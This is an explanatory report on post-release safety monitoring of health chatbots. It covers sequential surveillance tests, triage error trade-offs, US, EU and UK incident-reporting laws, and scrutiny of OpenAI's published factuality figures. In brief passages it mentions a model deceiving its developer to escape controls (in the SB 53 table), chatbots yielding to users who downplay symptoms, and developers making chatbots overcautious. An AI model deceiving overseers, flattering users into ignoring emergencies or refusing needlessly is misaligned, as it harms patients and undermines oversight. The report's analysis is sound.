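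One case rarely establishes a pattern. According to *Clinical assessment*, UMC's staff typically need several reports of the same event, which they assess together using the Bradford Hill criteria, a 1965 list that includes the strength of an association and whether it appears consistently in different settings. They also review the scientific literature before deciding whether to publish a signal. With a chatbot, six "possible" cases involving jaw pain and the same model version would be more convincing than one "probable" case, particularly if the model repeated the mistake in 40 of 100 reruns.

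A developer can act before answering all four questions. If the advice was wrong and the model keeps repeating it, the fault is worth fixing whether or not it harmed this woman. The other three questions matter more for compensation and for deciding whether to withdraw a model that also helps people.

### Compared with what?

The fourth question also applies to a chatbot's users as a whole, and people disagree about what to compare the chatbot with.

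The most demanding comparison is with a clinician. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, report that five expert telephone nurses chose the correct level of care 94.4 percent of the time on 50 written scenarios. GPT-5.2 alone was correct in 47 percent of a larger set of 566 that included those 50. But the scenarios test whether answers follow the guidelines that telephone nurses use, which GPT-5.2 could not see. Nurses also do worse with real callers. In north-west England, telephone clinicians underrated the urgency of about one in six patients whom emergency staff later considered very urgent.

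A search engine is a lower standard of comparison, and chatbots from 2024 did not meet it. In the Oxford experiment, Bean and colleagues found that the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people using their normal methods as for people using a chatbot. The two groups chose the right action about equally often.

The minimum standard for a model is how well people do without advice. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies. On average, people without help recognised 67.9 percent of emergencies, language models 66.7 percent and older symptom checkers 74.5 percent. The models recognised only 10.8 percent of cases where home care was enough, compared with 35.6 percent for people. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different cases, 17 of the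 19 had a high or unclear risk of bias, and the models predate 2025.

Girish Nadkarni, senior author on the Mount Sinai test, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real" because access to healthcare is limited. Comparing a chatbot with a doctor is irrelevant for someone who can't get an appointment, though it is fair for someone who could have phoned a free nurse line.

Averages can also hide the people a chatbot harms. Suppose that 680 of 1,000 people with an emergency would go to hospital unaided, and 750 go after asking a chatbot. That is a net increase of 70, but the chatbot may have persuaded 120 people to go and talked 50 others out of going. Withdrawing it would protect the 50, but the 120 would no longer go to hospital, so the developer should first try to find out what the 50 have in common.

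Before withdrawing a model, a developer should compare it with whatever its users would turn to next, which is probably an older version or another company's chatbot. When deciding whether to fix a fault, the developer should instead compare the model with the safest version it could offer. It should fix a fault that would take staff an afternoon, even if the model is already better than a search engine.

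### Testing every week

A developer that has released a new model will want to check every week whether missed emergencies have become more common. If they haven't, and the developer tests each week's data separately at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 percent. A developer that reacted to every alarm would soon withdraw a good model.

Vaccine researchers have the same problem. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, combined data from eight health plans every week to monitor a new meningitis vaccine, according to *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events*. It used the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give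 the formula. If c is the number of cases so far and μ is the number expected at the old rate, then whenever c is larger than μ:

**LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)**

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) measures how much better a higher rate explains the cases than the old rate does. Researchers announce a signal as soon as the LLR reaches a critical value. They set that value in advance so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period is 5 percent. If they plan to stop when μ, the number of cases expected at the old rate, reaches 20, the critical value is 3.63.

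Suppose a developer expected 10 missed emergencies by now and has found 20. The log-likelihood ratio is −10 + 20 × 0.693, or about 3.9, which is high enough to count as a signal. With 19 cases it would be 3.2, which is too low. A single test at this point would have needed only 16 cases, so testing repeatedly means four more emergencies must be missed before there is a signal.

The basic test can also signal after a single early case. If the developer expects one case a week, one case within the first 100 minutes would be enough. Kulldorff and Silva therefore suggest requiring a minimum of three to six cases before the test can signal. Requiring three lowers the critical value to 3.29, and the test then detects a doubled rate slightly sooner and more often.

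These are their results for a minimum of three cases, converted to weeks on the assumption that the old model would miss one emergency a week:

| True rate compared with the old model | Chance of a signal within 20 weeks | Average wait for that signal | Chance of a signal within 100 weeks | Average wait for that signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 49% | 8.7 weeks | 98% | 28.5 weeks |
| 2 times | 94% | 6.6 weeks | nearly 100% | 8.9 weeks |
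| 4 times | nearly 100% | 1.4 weeks | nearly 100% | 1.5 weeks |

A large increase shows up quickly, but a 50 percent increase could take more than six months to detect. By then the new model would have missed about 43 emergencies, 14 more than the old one. A company that confirmed 100 cases a week would detect the same increase in about two days.

MaxSPRT corrects for repeated testing but not for biased data, which can be the larger problem. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, tested outcomes that a flu vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe. They compared rates in vaccinated people with rates from the previous year, each month for nine months. Without any correction, 28.0 percent of these outcomes produced a false signal. MaxSPRT reduced that to 18.3 percent. It fell to 5.4 percent when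 the researchers also used the false signals to estimate and adjust for the bias. In simulations with biased data, that adjustment often made the test miss more real harms.

A change in data collection can look like a change in risk. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the Datalink's staff tested their method on an old whooping cough vaccine. The old vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, contrary to what earlier studies had led them to expect, probably because the health plans had become better at recording seizures. In the same way, a chatbot developer that improves its classifier halfway through the year could make its newest model look more dangerous.

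Late or revised data also cause problems, because most sequential tests assume that the data behind earlier tests stay the same, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out. Chatbot data may change when clinicians revise a label or a hospital record arrives months later. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, researchers monitored vaccines every month and reduced the expected number of cases to allow for cases that had not yet been reported to them.

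### The price of caution

A developer that confirms its model is missing emergencies could simply make the model more cautious. Take a million conversations about symptoms, 1,000 of which describe an emergency:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% | +5 points |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% | −5 points |
| Emergencies caught | 900 | 950 | +50 |
| People sent to emergency care unnecessarily | 49,950 | 99,900 | +49,950 |

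The model now tells nearly 1,000 more people to go to hospital unnecessarily for each additional emergency it catches. If one in ten missed emergencies leads to lasting damage, catching 50 more would prevent five such harms. But if everyone follows the advice, there would also be nearly 50,000 more unnecessary visits. If one in 10,000 of those delays another patient's care enough to cause lasting damage, the change would also cause about five harms. Hua and colleagues cite research that associates crowded emergency departments with delays and worse outcomes. They also cite evidence that clinicians override many automated warnings. Users might likewise learn to ignore a chatbot that keeps telling them to go to hospital.

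Their own results show that the effect of a change is hard to predict. Telling GPT-5.5 to be brief, safe and action-oriented reduced the share of cases in which it failed to recommend needed professional care from 23.3 to 5.5 percent, but raised unnecessary recommendations of care from 43.1 to 56.9 percent. The same instruction had the opposite effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, raising failures to recommend needed care from 6.2 to 17.8 percent and reducing unnecessary recommendations from 61.8 to 35.0 percent.

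A better design can sometimes reduce one error without increasing the other. GPT-5.2 alone over-triaged 44 percent of Janiszewski and colleagues' scenarios. Their system, ALLMTS, has the model choose one of 314 nursing guidelines and answer its yes-or-no questions. A fixed rule then selects the most urgent level of care that received a "yes". Over-triage fell to about 2 percent, and under-triage stayed low. However, the guidelines' publisher wrote each scenario to test one of those questions. ALLMTS also treats any symptom missing from the notes as absent. That may be safe when a nurse takes the notes, but members of the public often leave out important symptoms.

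Developers shouldn't decide alone how many unnecessary visits are worth one more detected emergency. A company is more likely to be sued over a missed heart attack than over unnecessary visits, so it has a reason to make its chatbot too cautious. Bean and colleagues raise this possibility, although they found no significant evidence that chatbots made people rate their symptoms as more urgent. But a company might also prefer a reassuring chatbot because people enjoy using it.

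Patients, emergency doctors and the public bodies that pay for care bear most of the consequences, so they should help to choose the balance between false alarms and missed cases, and publish it before anyone sees a model's results. The balance can vary by symptom and by place. More false alarms are acceptable for chest pain than for a mild rash, and an unnecessary visit costs patients more where they have to pay for it themselves.

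### Choosing a response

Many faults don't require a new model. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) suggests first changing the prompt, the sources a model retrieves or the interface. A developer can change the prompt within hours and reverse the change as quickly, so even weak evidence can justify it. The results with Claude Haiku show why the developer should measure both kinds of error before releasing the change to everyone.

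Retraining may fix a fault that instructions can't, but it takes longer and can create new faults elsewhere. Returning to the previous version, called rollback, is quicker and makes sense if the latest release introduced the fault and the previous version doesn't have worse ones.

Changing or withdrawing the model doesn't help people who have already received bad advice. If staff discover that the chatbot has been mistaking heart attacks for indigestion, some users from the day before may still be at home and in danger. Only a notice can reach them, and it should go to people who described those symptoms and explain what to do now, even though it will frighten some who are well.

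A developer can suspend only some of a chatbot's health answers. For example, it could stop the chatbot from assessing symptoms in babies and show a phone number instead. Suspending all health answers would send hundreds of millions of people elsewhere, so it requires evidence that the alternatives are safer.

The easier an action is to reverse, the less evidence developers should need to take it. One well-documented case and a fault that recurs in reruns could justify a new prompt or a narrow suspension. Withdrawing a whole model should usually require a series of cases or a signal from a sequential test. Developers should write down these thresholds before release, because after a publicised death they will be under pressure to overreact or to find reasons to wait. Kellogg and colleagues also want organisations to decide who is responsible for finding the cause and who needs to know if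 a model goes offline.

### When the model changes first

Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, and the journal published their results nearly 16 months later, in February 2026. OpenAI had released several newer models by then. The Mount Sinai test took less than two months from experiment to publication, but Mount Sinai describes it as fast-tracked. Even a developer's own sequential test can take longer than a model stays on the market.

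A company can reply that the evidence concerns an outdated model, as OpenAI apparently did about the Oxford study. That objection is sometimes fair, but if it always succeeded, a company could avoid every adverse finding by releasing models quickly enough. An unresolved warning sign should therefore still count against a new version until the developer has rerun the failed conversations and shown that the fault is gone. The reruns should include new variations, since the developer may have trained the model on the original cases. Investigators would also need access to retired versions to confirm what earlier users encountered.

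Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring for hospitals, which might help both when errors are few and when models change quickly. A hospital would group tasks that rely on the same ability, such as summarising or translating, and monitor them together rather than separately. In their hypothetical example, a model occasionally leaves information out of discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. The errors look insignificant in each task, but together they show that the model fails when the input is too long. One fix then works for all three tasks. A fault in one model would also prompt checks of related models, so the evidence would remain useful after an upgrade.

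Pooling cases across tasks makes a problem easier to detect when the tasks share a fault. Suppose a chatbot backs down whenever users play down their symptoms, and this doubles missed emergencies involving chest pain, headaches and breathlessness from four to eight for each symptom. The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) for each symptom is 1.5, far below the critical value of 3.63. Pooling them gives 24 cases against an expected 12, and an LLR of 4.6. But if only missed emergencies involving headaches have doubled, pooling gives 16 cases against an expected 12 and lowers the LLR to 0.6, so the developer is less likely to notice the problem than if it had monitored headaches separately.

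A model's abilities may also be a poor predictor of what happens to its users. Bean and colleagues compared models' scores on medical exam questions with the scores of people using the same models in matching scenarios, and found almost no correlation. In several cases the model scored over 80 percent on the questions while its users scored below 20 percent on the scenarios. Kellogg and colleagues include human interaction among the things to monitor, but they haven't tested their framework, and they leave the thresholds for action to future work.

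They also accept that the riskiest uses need their own monitoring, for example when a model recommends treatment without a human checking it. A consumer chatbot that tells people whether to go to hospital seems to belong in that group, so its developer would still need to count missed emergencies separately.

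## Who is legally required to report harm from health chatbots?

The 58-year-old woman in the earlier example, whose chatbot misidentified her heart attack as indigestion, has permanent heart damage, and the transcript shows the advice she got. If the chatbot is a medical device, its maker must report her injury to the US Food and Drug Administration within 30 days, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot probably has no duty to tell any US authority.

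### When software counts as a medical device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for uses such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Software can qualify, whether or not it contains a language model. The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to an FDA discussion paper quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such products through FDA review.

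Two chatbots built on the same model can therefore have different legal statuses. If a company advertises an app as a way to tell whether chest pain is a heart attack, the app is probably a device. A general-purpose assistant that answers the same question usually isn't, because its developer doesn't sell it for that purpose. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it wrote that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

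Even if a chatbot carries a disclaimer, FDA can infer the company's intent from its advertising and the product's design. OpenAI invites users to connect their medical records and publicises the story of the woman in Indonesia whom ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke. FDA could treat both as evidence of a medical purpose.

In 2016 Congress excluded some health software from the definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. A chatbot that plans workouts qualifies, but one that advises people whether their chest pain needs urgent care does not.

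Another exclusion covers decision support for health professionals. FDA updated its guidance on wellness products and decision support in January 2026. Under the decision support guidance, FDA considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement without replacing it, and whether the professional can check the reasons for a recommendation, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. A consumer chatbot can't rely on this exclusion when it advises a woman at home with jaw pain, because she isn't a health professional.

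Neither exclusion clearly covers a chatbot that does triage for the public, but FDA can choose not to enforce its rules. Its policy on device software lists products that it doesn't intend to regulate even if they meet the definition of a device. The list includes apps that use a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions, and apps that recommend what kind of health facility to visit. FDA wrote those examples with fixed questionnaires in mind. In January 2026, however, Marty Makary, then FDA's commissioner, told Fox Business that companies can offer software without FDA regulation if it simply provides information.

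A developer that calls its chatbot an information tool currently has little reason to expect FDA to treat it as a device, although advice to stay at home with a heart attack is hard to see as simply information.

### What device makers must report

The maker of a regulated device must report to FDA within 30 calendar days of learning that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The deadline is five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Permanent damage counts as a serious injury, so the woman's heart attack would qualify. "May have" is a low standard, so even a case that investigators rate only "possible" on the WHO-UMC scale could require a report.

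Makers must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. That could cover a case where a user ignored the chatbot's bad advice and went to hospital. But a malfunction is defined as a failure to perform as intended, and that definition is hard to apply to a chatbot. If the maker told FDA to expect the chatbot to miss 5 percent of emergencies, it could argue that a single miss is normal performance.

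The 30 days start when an employee learns of the event. A message like Scott Winters's about his rehabilitation arguably doesn't start the 30 days if no employee has read it. A company that never searches its logs would then have fewer reports to file than one that searches carefully, which gives companies a reason not to search.

Companies outside the device rules have a clearer duty to report data leaks than injuries. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires many companies that hold personal health records, but are not subject to HIPAA, to notify it and the affected people after a breach. OpenAI would probably have to report it if hackers stole medical records that users had connected to ChatGPT, but no similar federal rule applies when a user dies after following ChatGPT's advice.

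Almost no product on the market shows how the device rules would work for a chatbot. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that no medical device on sale uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics points to an UpDoc product that FDA cleared in December 2025. It describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician, so the product has little in common with a chatbot that answers any question.

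### FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, FDA's device centre published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. FDA leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

FDA also does not explain which chatbots are devices. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA acknowledges that "some or all" of the health uses of generative AI may fall outside its focus. The ideas below would therefore affect ChatGPT only if FDA first decided that all or part of it is a device.

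**Two measures of risk.** FDA would rate each function of a product on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts:

- It gives information without directing the user, as with a score for the risk of heart disease.
- It directs the user to do something, such as go to an emergency department.
- It takes action itself while a clinician supervises.
- It takes action with no supervision.

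The second scale measures how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone who relies on it. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department ranks high, even though the chatbot only writes text.

Several details in the paper are relevant to consumer chatbots. According to Innolitics, FDA doesn't accept that adding "talk to your doctor" makes an instruction less directive. FDA would also assess whole conversations, because a chatbot can begin with general information and end by directing what the user does. Winters's lawyers allege the same pattern during his month in the recliner. Patients may be at greater risk than clinicians because they are less able to spot a wrong answer. FDA would count both under-triage and over-triage as failures.

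**Testing before release.** FDA compares its approach to the way doctors qualify. A product would first go through standard tests, which FDA calls benchmarking, and then through tests in more realistic conditions, such as answering real patients' questions with the answers hidden from everyone involved in their care. One set of tests would measure how quickly the chatbot recognises an emergency as a conversation develops, and whether it reassures people too readily. The maker would have to test the finished product, not just the underlying language model.

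FDA is considering three methods for monitoring chatbots after release. One is re-benchmarking, which means repeating the original tests at intervals. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. The maker could also watch for drift, a gradual decline in performance that might happen because users have started to ask different questions.

Re-benchmarking would catch an update that made a chatbot worse at recognising heart attacks in women, as long as the tests include such cases. It would miss a danger that nobody had thought to test for, like the sodium bromide. Drift monitoring compares a product with its own past performance, so it would miss a chatbot that has given bad advice since launch.

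Clinician review could find both kinds of fault, but probably not quickly. If an app handles a million conversations a month and misses an emergency in 100 of them, clinicians who read 1,000 random conversations a month have about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one missed emergency each month. Over a year, they have a 30 percent chance of finding none of the 1,200 missed emergencies. FDA could improve the odds by requiring stratified samples.

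All three methods examine the chatbot's answers, not what happened to its users afterwards. FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee had discussed related ideas in November 2024, including reviewing transcripts and creating a central database of errors. Such a database could show that several products share a fault.

Many medical chatbots will run on a model that another company owns and can change without asking. FDA asks how the chatbot's maker should detect these changes. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give FDA a confidential file describing, for example, how their models tend to fail in healthcare and whether the developers promise to give notice of updates. FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information, according to Innolitics.

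### Should monitoring replace some testing?

Perhaps the paper's most important question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product if its maker monitors it closely after release. A chatbot maker could then run a smaller clinical study, or none, if it regularly checked real conversations.

Innolitics strongly favours the idea. It argues that a study before release covers one version of a product and one group of patients, while monitoring also covers later versions and patients. Innolitics sells this kind of work, so it would benefit financially, but its argument has merit because developers often replace a model before anyone finishes studying it.

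Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more sceptical that the trade will happen. Lenz, an expert on medical device regulation at a law firm, thinks FDA may need new legal powers for the monitoring. Under the current rules, a maker has to verify a released product again when it changes the design, but a generative model's performance can drift without a design change. FDA has suggested in guidance on other devices that data collected after release could make up for uncertainty beforehand, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

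The trade also moves risk from the company to its first users. If monitoring takes a year to find a fault, those users are in effect test subjects, and most won't know it. FDA could reduce this problem by requiring each maker to state in advance how rare a harm its monitoring could detect and by what date. The maker of the app in the example would have to admit that 1,000 random conversations a month are too few, and either enlarge the sample or do more testing before release.

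### What the comments asked for

The FDA accepted comments until October 19, 2026, and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

Provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best able to evaluate them (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is hard to dispute for consumer chatbots, since usually no doctor is involved. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, has called for oversight based on a product's risk.

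The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and model developers, supports the two scales in principle. But it wants FDA to decide whether a product is a device before rating its risk, and to publish clear criteria for both scales with examples. Otherwise, two makers could rate similar chatbots differently. It also fears that sharp boundaries between categories would lead companies to design products to fit the categories instead of addressing the real dangers.

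The Chamber also objects to treating products for patients as riskier only because patients use them. It would judge risk by what happens between the answer and the action, including whether a qualified person reviews the answer and how urgent the situation is. This test is reasonable, and a triage chatbot would count as risky under it, because when someone asks at night whether to call an ambulance, no qualified person reviews the answer and the user may have to act within minutes.

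FDA could take years to turn any of this into rules. Covington notes that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that important guidance came years later.

### State laws on chatbots and frontier models

Several states have passed reporting laws for AI companies, and some of them apply to OpenAI. None of the three laws below would require a report about the woman with the heart attack.

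**California's SB 243**, which took effect on January 1, 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It defines these as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. It probably covers ChatGPT, which many people use for company, though OpenAI could dispute that.

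From July 1, 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year, and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not identify users.

This is a count of the times the chatbot did something right. When ChatGPT Health failed to show its crisis banner in the Mount Sinai test, the failure would only have made the number in such a report slightly smaller, which could equally mean that fewer users were in distress. The law doesn't require companies to report suicides, and the reports don't cover physical emergencies.

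**California's SB 53** requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they assess risks, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

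The 24-hour rule sounds as if it might apply to a missed heart attack, but only if the event is a critical safety incident in the first place. The law recognises four kinds:

| Type of incident | Would a missed heart attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains access to the model's weights without permission, and a person is killed or injured | No, because nobody tampered with the model |
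| The developer loses control of the model, and a person is killed or injured | No, because the model was working as its developer had set it up, but gave a bad answer |
| The model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that raises the risk of a catastrophe | No, because the model gave wrong advice to a user and did not evade its developer |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | No, for the reasons below |

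A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon, or a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. If one fault in a chatbot led 500 people with heart attacks to stay at home, the number of victims would be large enough, but bad medical advice isn't a listed kind of incident, and 500 separate conversations might not count as a single incident.

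**New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That deadline is much shorter than California's, but the final version of the act closely follows California's definitions, so the woman's case would fall outside the law for the same reasons.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover triage, which isn't surprising because lawmakers wrote them with rare catastrophes in mind. But people who read that a company must report "critical safety incidents" could easily assume this includes users' deaths.

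### Bills in Congress

Two proposals from autumn 2026 could change the federal requirements, though neither is law. The first is a senator's draft bill that would give FDA new powers to oversee AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. More power over devices would do little for users of general-purpose chatbots if the definition of a device stayed the same. To cover the woman's case, Congress would have to give FDA authority over chatbots that do triage, regardless of what their developers say the intended use is, or create a separate duty to report harm.

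The second is a transparency bill that Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford introduced in September. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported that the bill would require certain AI companies to disclose information and that the FTC would enforce the requirement. In an earlier letter published by Senator Britt's office, the same two Democrats and two Republicans compared the public documents that describe AI models to nutrition labels. They urged companies to keep monitoring their models after release and to publish new developments that affect users' safety.

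That would be a useful habit for a developer that finds its chatbot missing heart attacks. But a developer could publish a description saying its model "sometimes underestimates urgent symptoms" without reporting to any authority how many people it knows have been hurt.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a House bill, has the same limitation. According to Alston & Bird, developers would have to disclose details such as the computing power used to train and run a model, and companies building on the model would have to link to those disclosures. A company selling a symptom checker could then point its users to information about the underlying model that doesn't cover how the symptom checker performs.

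### The European Union

EU law has three reporting duties that might apply to a health chatbot, one of which doesn't depend on what the developer claims the chatbot is for.

**Medical devices.** As in the US, software is a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The manufacturer must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone died or suffered an unexpected serious decline in health. The deadline is two days if there is a serious threat to public health. A manufacturer that isn't sure whether an incident qualifies must report it anyway.

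These rules can apply to missed emergencies because European guidance covers indirect harm, in which a device leads to a wrong decision rather than injuring someone itself. Examples in the guidance include delayed diagnosis and delayed treatment. If the woman's chatbot were a device, its manufacturer couldn't avoid reporting the case by arguing that the blocked artery, not the software, had damaged her heart.

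Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Serious incidents include those that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health. Providers must generally report within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death.

The list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage of patients. An app sold for triage should qualify, but a general-purpose chatbot probably doesn't if its developer neither intends nor promotes it for that use. If the AI is itself a medical device, the manufacturer reports health harms under the device rules, and Article 73 requires it to report only violations of fundamental rights in addition.

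The duty also does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed that year to delay them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as emergency triage, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 73 has little practical effect on health chatbots.

**The most capable general-purpose models.** Article 55 of the same act applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose what the EU calls systemic risk, which include the most capable models. These developers must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

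Article 55 applies to the model whatever its use, so a developer can't avoid it by saying that the chatbot isn't for diagnosis. The act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to one person's health. On a plain reading, if the woman lived in Lyon, used a chatbot running on one of these models and suffered permanent heart damage because of its advice, the model's developer would have to report the harm. Under a code of practice that several large developers have signed, they have 15 days to report serious harm to health and 10 days to report a death.

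A developer could object that lawmakers wrote Article 55 for systemic risks, not individual medical errors. The definition also refers to AI systems, while the duty falls on providers of models. And developers can only report cases they know about, which again gives companies a reason not to look. Still, Article 55 comes closest among these laws to requiring the developer of a general-purpose chatbot to report a missed heart attack. The Commission could make it much more useful by stating whether harmful medical advice counts.

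### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the duty to report again depends on whether the chatbot is a medical device. In 2023, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model developed or adapted for a medical purpose is likely to be one.

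Manufacturers of devices in Great Britain have had stricter duties since June 2025. They must report a serious threat to public health to the MHRA within two days, a death or an unexpected serious decline in health within 10 days, and other serious incidents within 15 days. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

### The reporting duties compared

The last column considers a general-purpose chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims for it.

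| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Does it cover a general-purpose chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or had a malfunction likely to do so if repeated | 30 calendar days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | FDA | Usually not |
| California SB 243 | No single event; companies report yearly totals of crisis referrals | Every year from July 1, 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention | Probably, if it can act as a companion, but not for physical emergencies |
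| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | The largest models, but not for a missed heart attack |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | The largest models, but not for a missed heart attack |
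| EU device rules | A serious incident with a device | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline; 2 for a public health threat | National device authority | Usually not |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, from December 2027 for triage | A serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death | National market surveillance authority | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes for the most capable models, though its use for medical advice is unsettled |
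| Device rules in Great Britain | A serious incident with a device | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline; 2 for a public health threat | MHRA | Usually not |

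## How far can voluntary company disclosure be trusted?

The law rarely requires developers of general-purpose chatbots to report missed emergencies, so the public depends on what companies choose to publish. These claims are hard to check, including the figure OpenAI has published about errors in real health conversations.

### OpenAI's 71 percent

OpenAI reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 18, 2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant had made ChatGPT better at health questions. It had released the model in May, including to free users. Its evidence included results from "privacy-preserving monitors" that look for possible factual errors in ChatGPT's health responses. OpenAI said the share of responses with "at least one flagged factuality issue" had fallen by 71 percent in two months, based on a comparison of recent health traffic, which it put at billions of messages a week.

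The text contains no other result from the monitors. A reader would need several more facts to know whether ChatGPT has become safer for people with chest pain. The first is the share of responses that had a flagged error two months earlier. A 71 percent fall could take that share from 10 percent to 2.9 percent, which would leave 29 million flagged responses in every billion, or from 0.1 percent to 0.029 percent, which would leave 290,000.

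OpenAI has published starting rates before. Its earlier chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which isn't specific to health, shows that 20.6 percent of GPT-4o's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 11.6 percent for a newer model, gpt-5-main. That is a fall of 44 percent, but the share of individual claims that were wrong fell by only 26 percent, from 12.9 to 9.6 percent. The newer model also made fewer claims per response, so each response had fewer chances to contain an error. If GPT-5.5 Instant gives shorter answers than its predecessor, that alone would account for some of the 71 percent.

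The monitors' mistakes could bias the result in either direction. Suppose the flagged share fell from 10 to 2.9 percent, a 71 percent drop. If false alarms made up 2 percentage points both times, real errors fell from 8 to 0.9 percent, an 89 percent drop, and OpenAI understated its progress. But if there were no false alarms and the monitors caught only half as large a share of the new model's errors because they were subtler, real errors fell by just 42 percent.

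People may also have asked different questions in June. Suppose the monitors flag 20 percent of answers about symptoms and 2 percent of other health answers. If symptom questions fell from 20 to 15 percent of health questions, the overall rate would fall by 16 percent, from 5.6 to 4.7 percent, without any change in the model. A shift of this size couldn't explain most of OpenAI's result, but readers can't adjust for it because OpenAI's text doesn't break the figure down by type of question.

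The biggest problem is that a chatbot can miss an emergency without making a factual error. In the earlier example of the woman with a swollen calf, every statement in the chatbot's reply about compression socks could be true, so a monitor that checks facts would not flag it. OpenAI's text gives no count of missed emergencies, which could have fallen, stayed the same or risen while factual errors fell by 71 percent.

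OpenAI's better evidence about emergencies comes from comparing models with physicians. The company asked physicians to write responses to what it calls representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with responses from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models. It also found fewer cases in which GPT-5.5 Instant missed red flags or failed to refer the user to care.

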